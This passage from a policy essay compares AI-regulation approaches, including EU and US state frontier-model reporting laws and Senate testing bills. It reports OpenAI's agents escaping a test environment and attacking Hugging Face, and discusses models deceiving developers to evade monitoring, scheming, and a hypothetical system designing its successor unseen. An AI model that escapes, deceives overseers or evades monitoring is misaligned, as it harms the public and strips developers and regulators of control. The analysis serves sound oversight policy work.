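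This is a good argument against the licence but a weaker one against a legal category of superintelligence, because a category can trigger mild duties as well as severe ones. If developers only had to report their progress towards superintelligence, a mistaken premise would only lead to some unnecessary paperwork. A reviewer in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, interprets Narayanan and Kapoor as opposing only overly aggressive safety laws, such as SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024. But the reviewer also attributes to the essay the view that anything done today to prepare for superintelligence will prove misdirected, which would count against mild preparation too.

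### Resilience and nonproliferation

Resilience is a society's capacity to absorb harm and keep working. Nonproliferation, a term from nuclear arms control, means limiting how many people can obtain powerful AI. For example, an attacker might want AI's help in making a virus. Screening orders for synthetic DNA is a resilience measure, meant to keep the attacker from getting the materials even with good advice. A nonproliferation measure would be to ban open models, which anyone can download and run, to keep the attacker from getting that advice.

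A government could do both, but the two conflict because resilience also requires defenders to have good AI. Hospitals and power companies need capable models to find the weaknesses in their own software before attackers do, and open models give them access to such tools. Narayanan and Kapoor also value open models because they increase competition, which keeps a few companies from controlling the technology. A ban would mean losing both the defensive tools and the competition that open models provide.

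| Measure | If AI is a normal technology | If uncontrollable superintelligence is possible |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency, incident reports and whistleblower protection | Helps | Helps |
| Encouraging open models | Spreads power and equips defenders | Could make a superintelligence harder to control |
| Licensing a few developers and banning open models | Concentrates power and creates single points of failure | Makes developers easier to monitor |

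Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge the danger of open models in the right-hand column, and conclude that a compromise between the two worldviews is unlikely to work. They advise governments to encourage openness cautiously and to be ready to change course. But nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it, so if a released model proved dangerous, a government could restrict only later ones.

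*AI as Normal Technology* is more convincing on enforcement. Knowledge of how to build capable models is already widespread and training is getting cheaper, so a ban would need increasing surveillance to keep working. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, accepts that misuse could kill thousands or millions of people but still thinks strict nonproliferation would be "ineffective and freedom-damaging". So one can prefer resilience without believing that AI is a normal technology. Leicht, in *Locked Down*, is more pessimistic about both options. He expects open models on consumer hardware to pose today's frontier risks unless someone intervenes, and says many people find the likely interventions almost as appalling as the risks.

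### What the authors said in 2026

In May 2026, the journalist Derek Thompson agreed with Kapoor and Narayanan in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* that AI was changing the labour market slowly, but he thought its risks were abnormal because dangerous abilities can emerge that even the developers did not expect. He concluded that this could justify stopping companies from selling some products. They replied the same month in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, again for the Knight First Amendment Institute.

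The reply concedes that an attacker doesn't have to wait for a large organisation to adopt AI, so slow adoption gives little protection against misuse. Safety then depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a given tool. Kapoor and Narayanan are fairly hopeful about software. Automated tools have for years found vulnerabilities on a scale no human could match, and although anyone could download them, they mainly helped defenders. But Kapoor and Narayanan also expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk, and don't think the transition will be smooth.

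Narayanan and Kapoor call an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it acts on anticipated harm, restricts people not directly responsible for it, or bypasses normal lawmaking, for instance by emergency declaration. Licensing every powerful model would rank high on this scale. Voluntary tests before release rank fairly low, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept that such tests, done well, could give defenders time to prepare. They think nonproliferation can gain at most a few months, because open models are only that far behind the best closed ones. But Lehane's point that defenders can use such a delay still holds for software.

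They also say that governments have neglected resilience because it needs legislation, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president can restrict an AI company with a single order. This explanation is plausible, but their own proposal depends on the kind of competent policymaking that they say the US federal government lacks.

In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk at a machine-learning conference in July, Narayanan (2026) added that the normal-technology framework holds "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He said that people should take this possibility seriously, but that no milestone in a laboratory would suddenly put everyone out of work. He gave the talk before the attack on Hugging Face became public. In August, he and Kapoor published *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, an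 essay they described as early evidence from two case studies. If the framework stops applying at a discontinuity, lawmakers need some way to know that one has begun, and providing it is much of the purpose of a superintelligence category.

### Other reasons to postpone strict rules

Winter and Bullock recommend a similar policy, though their expectations are nearly opposite. They think there is a real chance of transformative AI within ten years, and that an early version of recursive self-improvement is already under way. They oppose strict rules for now because governments are bad at predicting technology and slow to undo their mistakes. In 1992, for example, Congress passed a law about home taping, and the personal computer soon made most of it obsolete.

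Their strategy, radical optionality, is to build up the state's ability to regulate before deciding what the regulations should be. Governments would hire experts, test models, protect whistleblowers, and require developers to report and eventually to accept audits. Winter and Bullock would spend almost without limit on this, because they think the stakes are high enough that even a 5% chance of helping would justify the money. They consider the burden on companies small. They estimate that an abandoned federal reporting rule would have required about five developers to send one email every few months. They leave out broader emergency powers because they fear a government would abuse them.

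Preparation is useful only if the government can act on it quickly, and Congress passed just 27 laws in 2023. Winter and Bullock suggest "if-then" rules, which a legislature passes in advance and which take effect when a specified event occurs. But writing such a rule for superintelligence still requires defining the category. They also want definitions that an agency can update, and California's SB 1047 shows why. The bill would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Months after the legislature passed it, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million.

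Dean Ball, a former White House staffer, opposes regulating all of AI with one law. According to Buteau's *Lessons from Dean W. Ball*, he believes no single law can control an industrial revolution, although he does propose targeted ones. Wiblin, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, reports that Ball thinks some form of superintelligence is very likely within 20 years. But Ball also thinks democratic government is "sort of meant to be reactive", and in the same interview he considered it fairly unlikely that a superintelligence would turn against humanity. The International Center for Law & Economics' *AI Risk and the Very Large Hammer* finds a tension in his writing between a strong case against broad advance regulation and risks in cybersecurity and biosecurity that are hard to dismiss.

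Ball is surely right that nobody could write one statute for everything an industrial revolution changes, but a superintelligence law could cover just one dangerous kind of AI development. The United States similarly made steamboats safer by law without trying to control industrialisation as a whole. A bigger problem for his position is that reactive government works only when there is time to react. Whether there would be time depends partly on how plausible loss of control is. Ball's interviewer said that how plausible a person finds it is probably the best single predictor of their views on AI governance.

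### If society does not survive the first failure

Resilience has worked against computer attacks because people were able to learn from them. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that in the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down major websites. Engineers then built better defences. Bostrom argues that nobody could learn from an existential catastrophe in this way. Humanity has survived every technological disaster so far, so past disasters cannot show that resilience would be enough against an existential one.

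This objection can be partly answered, because resilience includes measures taken in advance. DNA screening, for example, works against the first attack as well as later ones. Layered defences also make a single failure less likely to become a catastrophe. But people can build defences only against the routes they have thought of, and a superintelligence might find others. Narayanan and Kapoor would reply that this assumes a kind of system they doubt is possible. It does, but they also want policies to be harmless if their assumptions are wrong. Relying on resilience alone fails that test because it could be fatal if superintelligence is possible.

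### Adoption inside an AI laboratory

The obstacles that slow AI adoption in hospitals and factories are mostly absent inside an AI company. The company uses its own model, so it has no customer to persuade and usually needs no regulator's approval. Much of the work is writing code, which a computer can often check in minutes. In this respect, automating AI research resembles AlphaZero learning chess more than it resembles developing a self-driving car. Late in 2026 Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "Superintelligence is arriving" and that forthcoming models could automate AI research, according to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*. An executive's forecast is not strong evidence, and companies' own measurements still show only partial automation, but the argument about obstacles doesn't depend on his timeline.

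Narayanan and Kapoor list some limits on research itself. Computing power is scarce and expensive, and AI researchers tend to crowd around popular ideas and neglect others. They also expect automation to increase gradually, since AI development already relies heavily on AI. These are reasonable grounds for doubting a sudden jump. But they have little to do with how cautiously hospitals buy software, so slow adoption in the wider economy is little evidence of the pace inside a laboratory.

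A narrower rule could deal with this without licensing all powerful AI. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* recommends that the US prepare specifically for the automation of AI research. Any intervention would target only development that could lead to serious and irreversible harm, and would keep the slowdown to a minimum. The Institute for Progress likewise recommends both investing in resilience and managing the risks of automated research. Such a rule wouldn't need to define superintelligence, because it would apply to automated AI research inside a few companies. It seems better than relying on resilience alone, and it would leave most of the economy to ordinary law.

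### Systems A and B under these policies

Narayanan and Kapoor's policy suits System A, which is sold to firms, well. The 3×10^26 operations used to train it would not matter much, and existing regulators would deal with its uses. A banking regulator, for example, would look at how lenders used it. Its developer would have transparency duties and would have to report serious failures. The government would monitor its use and strengthen the safety net for people who lost their jobs. Red-teaming would focus less on System A itself than on whether hospitals and power grids could withstand attackers who had it.

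Their policy offers much less protection against System B, which is still inside the company. Without a superintelligence category, no new duty would begin when the developer finished training B, and regulators of banks or medicine would have no role because B has no customers. Transparency rules or a whistleblower might reveal it. Until then, the main protection would be whatever limits the company had placed on B's access to the company's computers. If B designed its own successor, that would arguably be the discontinuity for which Narayanan makes an exception, and the change of course that the 2025 essay recommends could come too late.

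Winter and Bullock's reporting and audits could reveal System B earlier, and the government would have experts ready to assess it. But the government could stop B only if the legislature had already given it that power, most likely through an if-then rule. Ball's reactive approach would work less well for B than for System A. Office workers would notice A and could demand a response from their representatives, but the public could not react to B without knowing it existed.

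## Capability reporting in the EU, California, New York and Illinois

The European Union, California, New York and Illinois have each passed a law that requires developers to report on their most capable models. A government could learn from these reports about a system like B while it is still inside the company. None of the four laws has a legal category for superintelligence. They put all frontier models on one scale of risk, so a developer that replaced System A with System B would stay under the same law.

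### Who has to report

The EU's AI Act (2024) places extra duties on "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The European Commission describes systemic risks as risks of large-scale harm from the most advanced models at any given time, or from other models with an equivalent impact. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if its training took more than 10^25 operations. According to the Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), a model can pose systemic risk because it is very capable or because it has a significant impact on the EU's internal market for other reasons. This single category therefore covers both capabilities and effects, and could include a very capable model with few customers or a mediocre model that half of Europe's banks relied on.

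A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. According to the Act's preamble, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, developers allocate computing power in advance, so notice can come before training ends. A developer may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold. If a developer fails to report such a model, the Commission can still designate it as posing systemic risk, according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 52 AI Act Procedure*.

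The three American laws share a core regulatory template, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The first was the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53) in 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* followed, and the governor signed its final version in March 2026. In July the governor of Illinois signed the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315). The New York and Illinois laws take effect on 1 January 2027.

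All three state laws define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, counting its affiliates. Every frontier developer has to report serious incidents, but only large ones have to assess and report on catastrophic risks.

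The revenue test works well for the developer of System A, which earns its money by selling the model, but not for a laboratory that was funded by investors and sold nothing until it had built superintelligence. Such a company could train System B without becoming "large", and would owe no reports on how it used B internally. The California Legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier, but a company that can pay for 3×10^26 operations is not small. Counting money raised as well as revenue would close this gap.

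The compute test has a similar weakness. If better methods had let the developer build System B with 9×10^25 operations, the three states' laws would not have covered it, although the EU's lower threshold would have. California tries to plan for this by requiring its Department of Technology to review the definitions every year from 2027, taking into account whether outsiders can verify who is covered. The department can only recommend changes for the legislature to enact. The European Commission can change its own threshold by a delegated act, which is quicker than passing a new law.

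SB 53's findings also state that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and may need further legislation. Any law aimed at the frontier has this problem, as does OpenAI's 2026 proposal when an open model catches up with Astra two years later. California's fixed compute threshold handles it somewhat better, because a model trained with more than 10^26 operations stays covered however far the leaders advance.

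### What the reports contain

Under Article 55 of the AI Act, developers of models with systemic risk must evaluate them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The evaluation must include adversarial testing, which can be internal or external. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024) notes that a developer must do the evaluation before first placing the model on the market.

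The voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) details how developers can meet their Article 55 duties. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, calls the code's safety chapter the clearest statement so far of how the EU expects developers to test and secure frontier models. A developer that does not sign the code still has these duties and must show in some other way that it meets them.

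Signatories have to analyse at least four kinds of risk, which the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists as weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. They consider what a model can do, what it tends to do and what its surroundings allow it to do. They therefore have to examine loss of control in every covered model, even if it is well short of superintelligence. This is an advantage of the European approach, since passive loss of control can happen with a system like A.

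The American laws rely on a "frontier AI framework", which each large developer writes itself and must publish and follow. The framework explains how the company decides whether a model's capabilities could be catastrophic, how it responds to such capabilities, how it protects unreleased models from theft and how it manages risk from its own use of them. When the company releases a new frontier model, it must also publish a transparency report that summarises its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators.

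All three states define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The harm must involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evading the control of its developer or user. The definition therefore covers evading control, the danger people most associate with superintelligence, alongside dangers that much weaker systems could pose.

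The definition leaves out almost everything that System A would do to the economy. Lost jobs do not count as property damage, and the statutes expressly exclude falls in the value of shares. If System A put a million clerks out of work, its developer would not have to report this as a catastrophe. A government that wanted figures on job losses would need a separate law.

| | EU | California | New York | Illinois |
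|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^25 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 |
| Who receives reports | AI Office of the European Commission | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and attorney general |
| Deadline for a serious incident | 2 to 15 days under the Code, depending on severity | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
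| Deadline if lives are in imminent danger | Same scale | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Summary of risk from internal use | No separate duty in the Act | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on a schedule the office accepts | Every three months, or on a schedule the agency accepts |
| Annual outside audit | No | No | No | From 2028 |

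Under the European rules, signatories that report an incident must send updates every four weeks until they have resolved it, and a final report within 60 days after that, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that tracks companies' safety practices. Signatories must also look for incidents themselves, for instance in media reports and research papers. California invites developers to amend their first report if they learn more, but does not require them to.

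### Incidents that hurt nobody

Few events trigger the short American deadlines, so they matter less than they seem to. The three states recognise four kinds of "critical safety incident". Three of them require harm to have occurred. These are unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) that leads to death or injury, harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth, which can occur without harm to anyone, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. Such deception does not count if it happens in a test designed to provoke it.

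The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents is hard to classify under these definitions. Most people would call it a loss of control, but it would qualify only if somebody was injured, the damage passed $1 billion, or the agents used deception against OpenAI itself. Lawyers could disagree about whether slipping out of a test environment is deception. OpenAI published a report on the attack, but the statutes might not have required it to report anything to a state.

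Near misses like this are the most useful incidents to report, because they reveal a weakness before it kills anyone. Aviation regulators have collected reports of near misses for decades for the same reason. The definition of loss of control would cover these cases if it no longer required injury. Developers would file more reports, some about trivial escapes, but a short statement of what happened takes little work.

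### Federal orders and the White House Accord

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 created the first American reporting rule for frontier models. It required the Commerce Department to collect information from companies developing models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The companies had to report their current and planned training activities, how they protected model weights, and their red-teaming results. Because the order covered planned training, it could have alerted the government to System B before training began, earlier than any of the state laws would, but it would not have distinguished B from A, which uses the same compute.

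President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and AGORA, a database of AI laws, lists it as defunct in its entry *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*. In June 2026 he signed a new order on reviewing frontier models. According to PPC Land (2026), both orders reflect the idea that the government should be able to see powerful models before the public gets them. A draft of the new order allowed 90 days for review. Trump delayed signing it after the industry objected, and the final version allows 30 days. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google praised the order.

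The next president can quickly and unilaterally revoke an executive order. State statutes last longer, but SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it. All three states let a developer meet the incident-reporting rules by following an equivalent federal standard that the state has approved. Illinois also requires that standard to include independent audits.

On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, though Trump called it "morally binding".

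None of those commitments depends on what counts as "super intelligence". A company has the same auditor and the same committee whether its best model is System A or System B, so despite its name, the accord applies the same arrangements to every system, as the state laws do. It also commits companies to less. It includes no duty to report problems an outside auditor finds to a government, so the findings may never leave the company. Illinois, by contrast, requires large developers to publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

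### The argument for one scale

With a single scale, regulators and developers don't have to agree on what counts as superintelligence. If California had light rules for most AI and severe ones for superintelligence, the developer of System B would have good reasons to avoid testing B too thoroughly, to describe it as an improved System A, and to fight the classification in court while B stayed in use. That dispute would probably be long, since experts cannot agree on whether Astra is AGI. Under SB 53, the developer would gain nothing from these tactics because its duties are the same either way.

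One boundary remains, at the bottom of the scale, and developers can dispute it too, especially in the EU, where the law allows them to argue that a model above the threshold poses no systemic risk. But a mistake there usually does less harm. Wrongly covering a harmless model creates some unnecessary paperwork, while a model that escapes the strict rules at a boundary drawn around superintelligence could be the most dangerous one in the world.

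Regulators would also get a continuous record. If a developer ran comparable tests on every model and reported the results, System B would appear as a sudden jump from System A. A regulator that started collecting reports only after someone declared a system superintelligent would have no earlier results to compare them with.

The claim that duties on one scale grow with capability is only partly true of the laws in force. The American statutes have two steps, one for compute and one for revenue. Any finer steps are in the companies' frameworks, which must describe the thresholds a company uses and "may include multiple-tiered thresholds". A company might decide that a model able to guide a novice through making a pathogen needs stronger filters, and that a model able to replace the company's researchers needs the board's approval before anyone uses it. The company could be fined for ignoring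 those steps, but the law doesn't prescribe them. A company close to a step can also move that step, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days.

Letting companies write the steps was reasonable in 2025, when few outsiders knew enough to do it. The California Legislature noted that the major developers had already adopted such frameworks voluntarily, and it wanted to make their reporting consistent. But as a result, the companies design the upper part of the scale that is supposed to restrain them. Legislators could keep the single scale and add a few compulsory steps of their own, especially for models that do AI research.

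Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois bill in the state's House, made a broader case for this kind of law by comparing AI with cars, electricity and air travel. He said governments had built safeguards for those technologies rather than banning them or leaving them alone, according to the Daily Herald. The comparison suits System A well but System B less well, because none of those technologies could design improved versions of itself.

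### A report does not stop anything

One objection to these laws is that they let governments learn about a danger but not do much about it. None of the three state laws gives an agency the power to halt training, forbid internal use or block a release. If System B's developer told California that B could probably evade the company's monitoring, and kept using B while following the company's own framework, the developer would not violate SB 53.

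The fines are also small. California can seek at most $1 million per violation. New York can seek $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and Latham & Watkins (2026) gives the same amounts for Illinois. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the revenue of the smallest company that counts as large. In each state, only the attorney general can sue for these penalties. A company can be fined for a missing report, a false statement or a breach of its framework, but not because its model is dangerous.

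Supporters of the laws reply that a government can't respond to a danger it doesn't know about. Center for AI Safety's *California’s SB-53 Passes the Legislature* says that governments need developers to disclose what their systems can do and how they manage the risks, so that governments can track and respond to those risks. Reports also create liability, because a company that must describe its risks to a state can be sued if the description is materially false. SB 53 protects employees who work on these risks if they tell the attorney general that the company has broken the law or poses a serious danger to the public.

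A legislature can later attach stronger powers to the same reports. An if-then rule of the kind Winter and Bullock favour needs a trigger, and an official report that a model has passed a certain test would be a good one. The EU already has some of these powers. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, the Commission can ask a developer to reduce a serious systemic risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, and it can fine a developer that fails to comply.

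The reply is convincing for System A. If reports showed that criminals were using A to break into hospitals, there would be time to warn the hospitals, press the developer to change the model and pass a law if the developer refused. The reply is less convincing for System B, because legislators would have to act between the report and the harm, which might be only weeks apart. Most legislatures cannot pass a statute that quickly. A reporting law would protect people much better against B if it came with a narrow emergency power, for instance to suspend internal use of a model for 30 days while outside experts examined it.

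Rules on sharing also affect whether a report reaches anyone who could act on it. California lets its emergency office pass incident reports to the governor, the legislature and the federal government, but the provision does not mention summaries of risk from internal use. The Illinois provision omits them too. New York expressly allows its office to send both kinds of document to other parts of government. California and Illinois would do well to copy New York, since the summaries are the most likely source of information about System B.

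### Checking what companies say

Illinois has gone furthest towards making the reports reliable. From 2028, large developers must hire an independent auditor every year. The developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and the fee cannot depend on the audit's result. The auditor can see unredacted documents and must assess the company's internal controls. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from documents that developers write about themselves to independent verification.

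However, the auditor reports only on whether the company has substantially complied with the law, including its duty to follow its own framework. If the framework promises a test for dangerous biological knowledge, the auditor can check that the company ran it. The law doesn't require the auditor to run its own test or say whether the company's test was any good, so an auditor could truthfully approve a company that fully carried out a weak plan.

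Some lawyers worry more about the burden on developers than about weak checks. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, see the Illinois law as part of a growing patchwork of state rules. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) makes a similar complaint about New York's 72-hour deadline, which differs from California's 15 days. The complaint is fair but minor, because the definitions are nearly identical and a developer that meets the shortest deadline meets them all. A patchwork would be a much greater burden if the states defined frontier models differently.

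### What a useful report would contain

A good report on System A would mostly describe what customers and criminals could do with it. It would list the capabilities the developer tested and the tools and prompts it used. It would also describe how much A helps someone trying to make a pathogen or break into a network, and what happened when testers tried to get around its safeguards. After release, the developer would add incidents, such as a fraud carried out with A's help. Existing laws require a fair amount of this, although the American transparency reports need only summarise the assessments.

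A report under the same headings would omit what matters most about System B before its release, because B has no customers. A report on B would have to state what the company uses it for, how many copies run at once, which computers and data they can reach, and whether anyone checks their work before it takes effect. It should also state how much of the company's AI research is done by AI. This figure is likely to be outsiders' earliest warning of recursive self-improvement, and none of the three state laws requires companies to report it.

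Two companies have published something close to it. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic said that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Humans still supervised that work. OpenAI reported on individual tasks instead, saying that humans helped with more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. In *Research acceleration* (2026), OpenAI says it is aiming for an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

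The figures are valuable, but they depend heavily on definitions. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code the company merged in May. The share of Anthropic's research "done by AI" was therefore over 80% by that measure and 26% by another three months later. A law that required companies to report the share without defining it would let each company choose the measure it preferred. OpenAI's figure covers only successful tasks, so it does not show how often the system failed outright.

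Another problem is that Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of the work Claude led, as the company notes. If those models tend to overrate or underrate Claude's part, the index will be wrong in the same direction every month, although it could still show a trend. An outsider can't guess the direction of the error from the company's interests, because a high figure may both impress investors and alarm regulators. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded from their August case studies that AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research, which also suggests that leading a project inside a company may involve less than it sounds.

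Outsiders could fix much of this cheaply. A regulator could publish one definition of "led", and an auditor could use it to judge a hundred randomly chosen research projects from their records. If the auditor found that AI had led 40 of them and the company had reported 26%, the regulator would know something was wrong. The auditor would need security clearance from the company, but Illinois already lets developers impose strict confidentiality rules on auditors, including review on the premises.

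Reporting frequency matters as well as accuracy. Anthropic's index rose from under 1% to 26% in six months. Quarterly reports would have recorded the rise, but an annual report in January 2026 would have shown almost nothing, and the next would not have been due until January 2027.

### Systems A and B under the reporting laws

System A is on sale and well above both compute thresholds, so nearly every duty applies to it. Only some apply to System B before its release.

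| Duty | System A | System B before release |
|---|---|---|
| Notice to the European Commission | Yes | Yes if the developer plans to sell B in the EU; otherwise doubtful |
| Evaluation and risk assessment under Article 55 | Yes | Due before B goes on the market; doubtful if it never does |
| Transparency report in the three states | Yes | No |
| Published framework in the three states | Yes | Yes, including risk from internal use |
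| Summary of risk from internal use | If the company uses A itself | Yes |
| Incident reports in the three states | Yes | Yes, but few incidents qualify |
| Illinois audit from 2028 | Yes | Yes, for compliance with the framework |

The EU's position is uncertain because the AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before placing them on the market. A developer that planned to sell B next year would probably have to notify the Commission during training, but one that described B as a permanent research tool could argue that the Act did not apply. If that argument succeeded, the EU would have no information about the system that might escape control, despite having thorough information about the one that disrupts offices.

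The American states do better here because their definition of catastrophic risk covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment" of a model. Only the transparency report is triggered by deployment, which means making the model available to a third party. New York and Illinois also forbid large developers from developing a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. This filing is closer to a business registration than a licence. It gives the company's names, offices, main owners and contacts, and doesn't have to mention System B.

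The quarterly summary of risk from internal use is therefore the duty most likely to reveal B. Suppose the developer sent one on 31 March and finished training B on 2 April. The next would be due at the end of June, by which time B could have been working on its successor for almost three months. In California the company could choose a longer schedule if it was reasonable, while in New York and Illinois the authorities would have to agree to one. The law requires a summary of "any assessment", so if the company had not yet assessed B, it might have nothing to send. Its own framework should prevent this, but only if it says when an assessment must take place.

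Location could also matter, because New York's law applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. It would cover System A once a New York firm bought it, but it might not cover System B if the staff who built it and the data centre that ran it were all outside the state.

Where the RAISE Act does apply, New York could deal with much of this without a new statute, because the act lets the state's new office consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. The office could ask developers to report what share of their AI research is done by AI, measured in a standard way, and to give notice within days of first using a new model to build its successor. The company could still continue, but New York would learn about System B in its first week of work and could tell the federal government.

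## Red-teaming under the Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Much of what developers report to regulators comes from tests they ran or paid for. The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) would have the US government test the most powerful models too. Senators Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, introduced the bill in September 2025. Unlike the EU's AI Act and the three state laws, it defines superintelligence.

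The sponsors gave different reasons for the bill. Hawley wanted Congress and the public to be better informed about AI's risks, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). Blumenthal complained that AI companies had "rushed to market with products that are unsafe for the public", as FedScoop reported. The bill would do a lot to inform Congress but little to keep unsafe products off the market.

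### Taking part without having to pass

The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would apply to any AI system trained with more than 10^26 operations. It has no revenue test, so it would fully cover the investor-funded laboratory that the state laws largely miss. The energy secretary could propose a different definition, but it would take effect only after Congress enacted a joint resolution approving it.

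Every covered developer would have to join a Department of Energy testing programme and, on request, hand over the system's code, training data, weights and other details. A developer that refused would pay at least $1 million a day. A year of refusal would bring the total to at least $365 million, almost three-quarters of the annual revenue above which California counts a developer as large.

The department would offer standardised, classified tests. Its red teams would need expertise comparable to that of sophisticated attackers, and their jailbreaks (ways of getting a model past its safety rules) would have to be at least as good as those that real attackers are likely to use. Independent assessors would do further tests where feasible. The developer would then get a formal report on the risks.

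The tests would measure how likely a system is to cause an "adverse AI incident". The term covers loss of control, use as a weapon by an adversary, threats to critical infrastructure, and scheming, in which a system deceives its designers or operators. It also covers a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition and healthy labour markets, so one programme would test for the typical harms of both transformative AI and superintelligence.

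The bill defines loss of control very broadly, to include any case in which a system acts against its instructions or beyond its intended scope, even if nobody is hurt. The attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents clearly qualifies, whereas lawyers could dispute whether it does under the state laws. An AI office assistant that ignores a request to keep a memo to one page also qualifies. The department would need its own scale of severity, or the number of trivial lapses in its data would obscure the serious ones.

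The bill bars anyone from deploying a covered system without complying, which means taking part and supplying the materials. It doesn't require government clearance, although Nextgov describes the daily fine as applying to a tool that operates without it. If the red team found that System A could guide a novice through making a pathogen, the developer would receive a report saying so and could start selling A the next day. The department might try to write a pass mark into its rules for participation, but the bill doesn't clearly give it that power.

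### A definition that leads to planning

The bill defines artificial superintelligence as AI that has all of the following characteristics, or that someone could easily modify to have them:

- it can work autonomously and effectively for long stretches, in open-ended environments and towards broad objectives;
- it can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks;
- it could potentially modify or enhance its own functions in ways that might plausibly get around human control, "posing substantial and unprecedented risks to humanity".

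The second characteristic is closer to AGI than to superintelligence as Bostrom defined it, because it requires a system only to match humans in most domains. Most hard cases therefore depend on the third characteristic, but it makes danger part of the definition. The developer of System B could argue that B was under control, posed no unprecedented risk and so wasn't superintelligence. System A probably falls outside the definition because it cannot do AI research unaided, though an official who thought someone could easily modify it might disagree.

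This loose wording matters little because, as under the state laws, a developer's duties are the same however officials classify its system. The definition mainly affects the duties of the department, which must help Congress determine whether AI systems could reach superintelligence. If superintelligence seems likely, the department must also develop options for preventing or managing it, "including potential nationalization".

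The department could prepare an option to nationalise a company, but nationalising it would need another act of Congress. The department's first full recommendations would be due within 360 days of the bill's enactment and could include licences, certification and continuous monitoring of AI hardware. It would update them every year, and the programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

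Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to strict rules based on speculative risks largely doesn't apply to a category that leads only to planning. But plans don't restrain anyone. If the energy secretary concluded in March that a company would have System B by June, Congress would have three months to turn an options paper into law.

### Senator Warner's version

Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, introduced a rival bill in July 2026, S. 5061, the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (U.S. Senate, 2026). It covers any model that performs well, or could after modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to national security, national economic security, or public health or safety. A new board of officials and outside experts would decide which capabilities meet that standard and periodically reassess the tests. The bill has no compute threshold or superintelligence category.

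This trigger would cover a dangerous model that a small company had trained with little compute, which S. 2938 would not cover. But capability is harder to measure than compute, so the board's standard would need to be precise enough for a company to tell in time whether the law applied.

At least 21 days before putting such a model on the market, its provider would have to give the National Security Agency (NSA), the US electronic intelligence agency, everything needed to run it, including the weights. A provider that failed to do so would have seven days to withdraw the model and hand it over, then face a fine of at least $100,000 a day. *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), by the law firm King & Spalding, points out that the provider would not need government approval to release the model, or even have to wait for the NSA to finish its tests. The agency would share guidance,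 which the provider could ignore.

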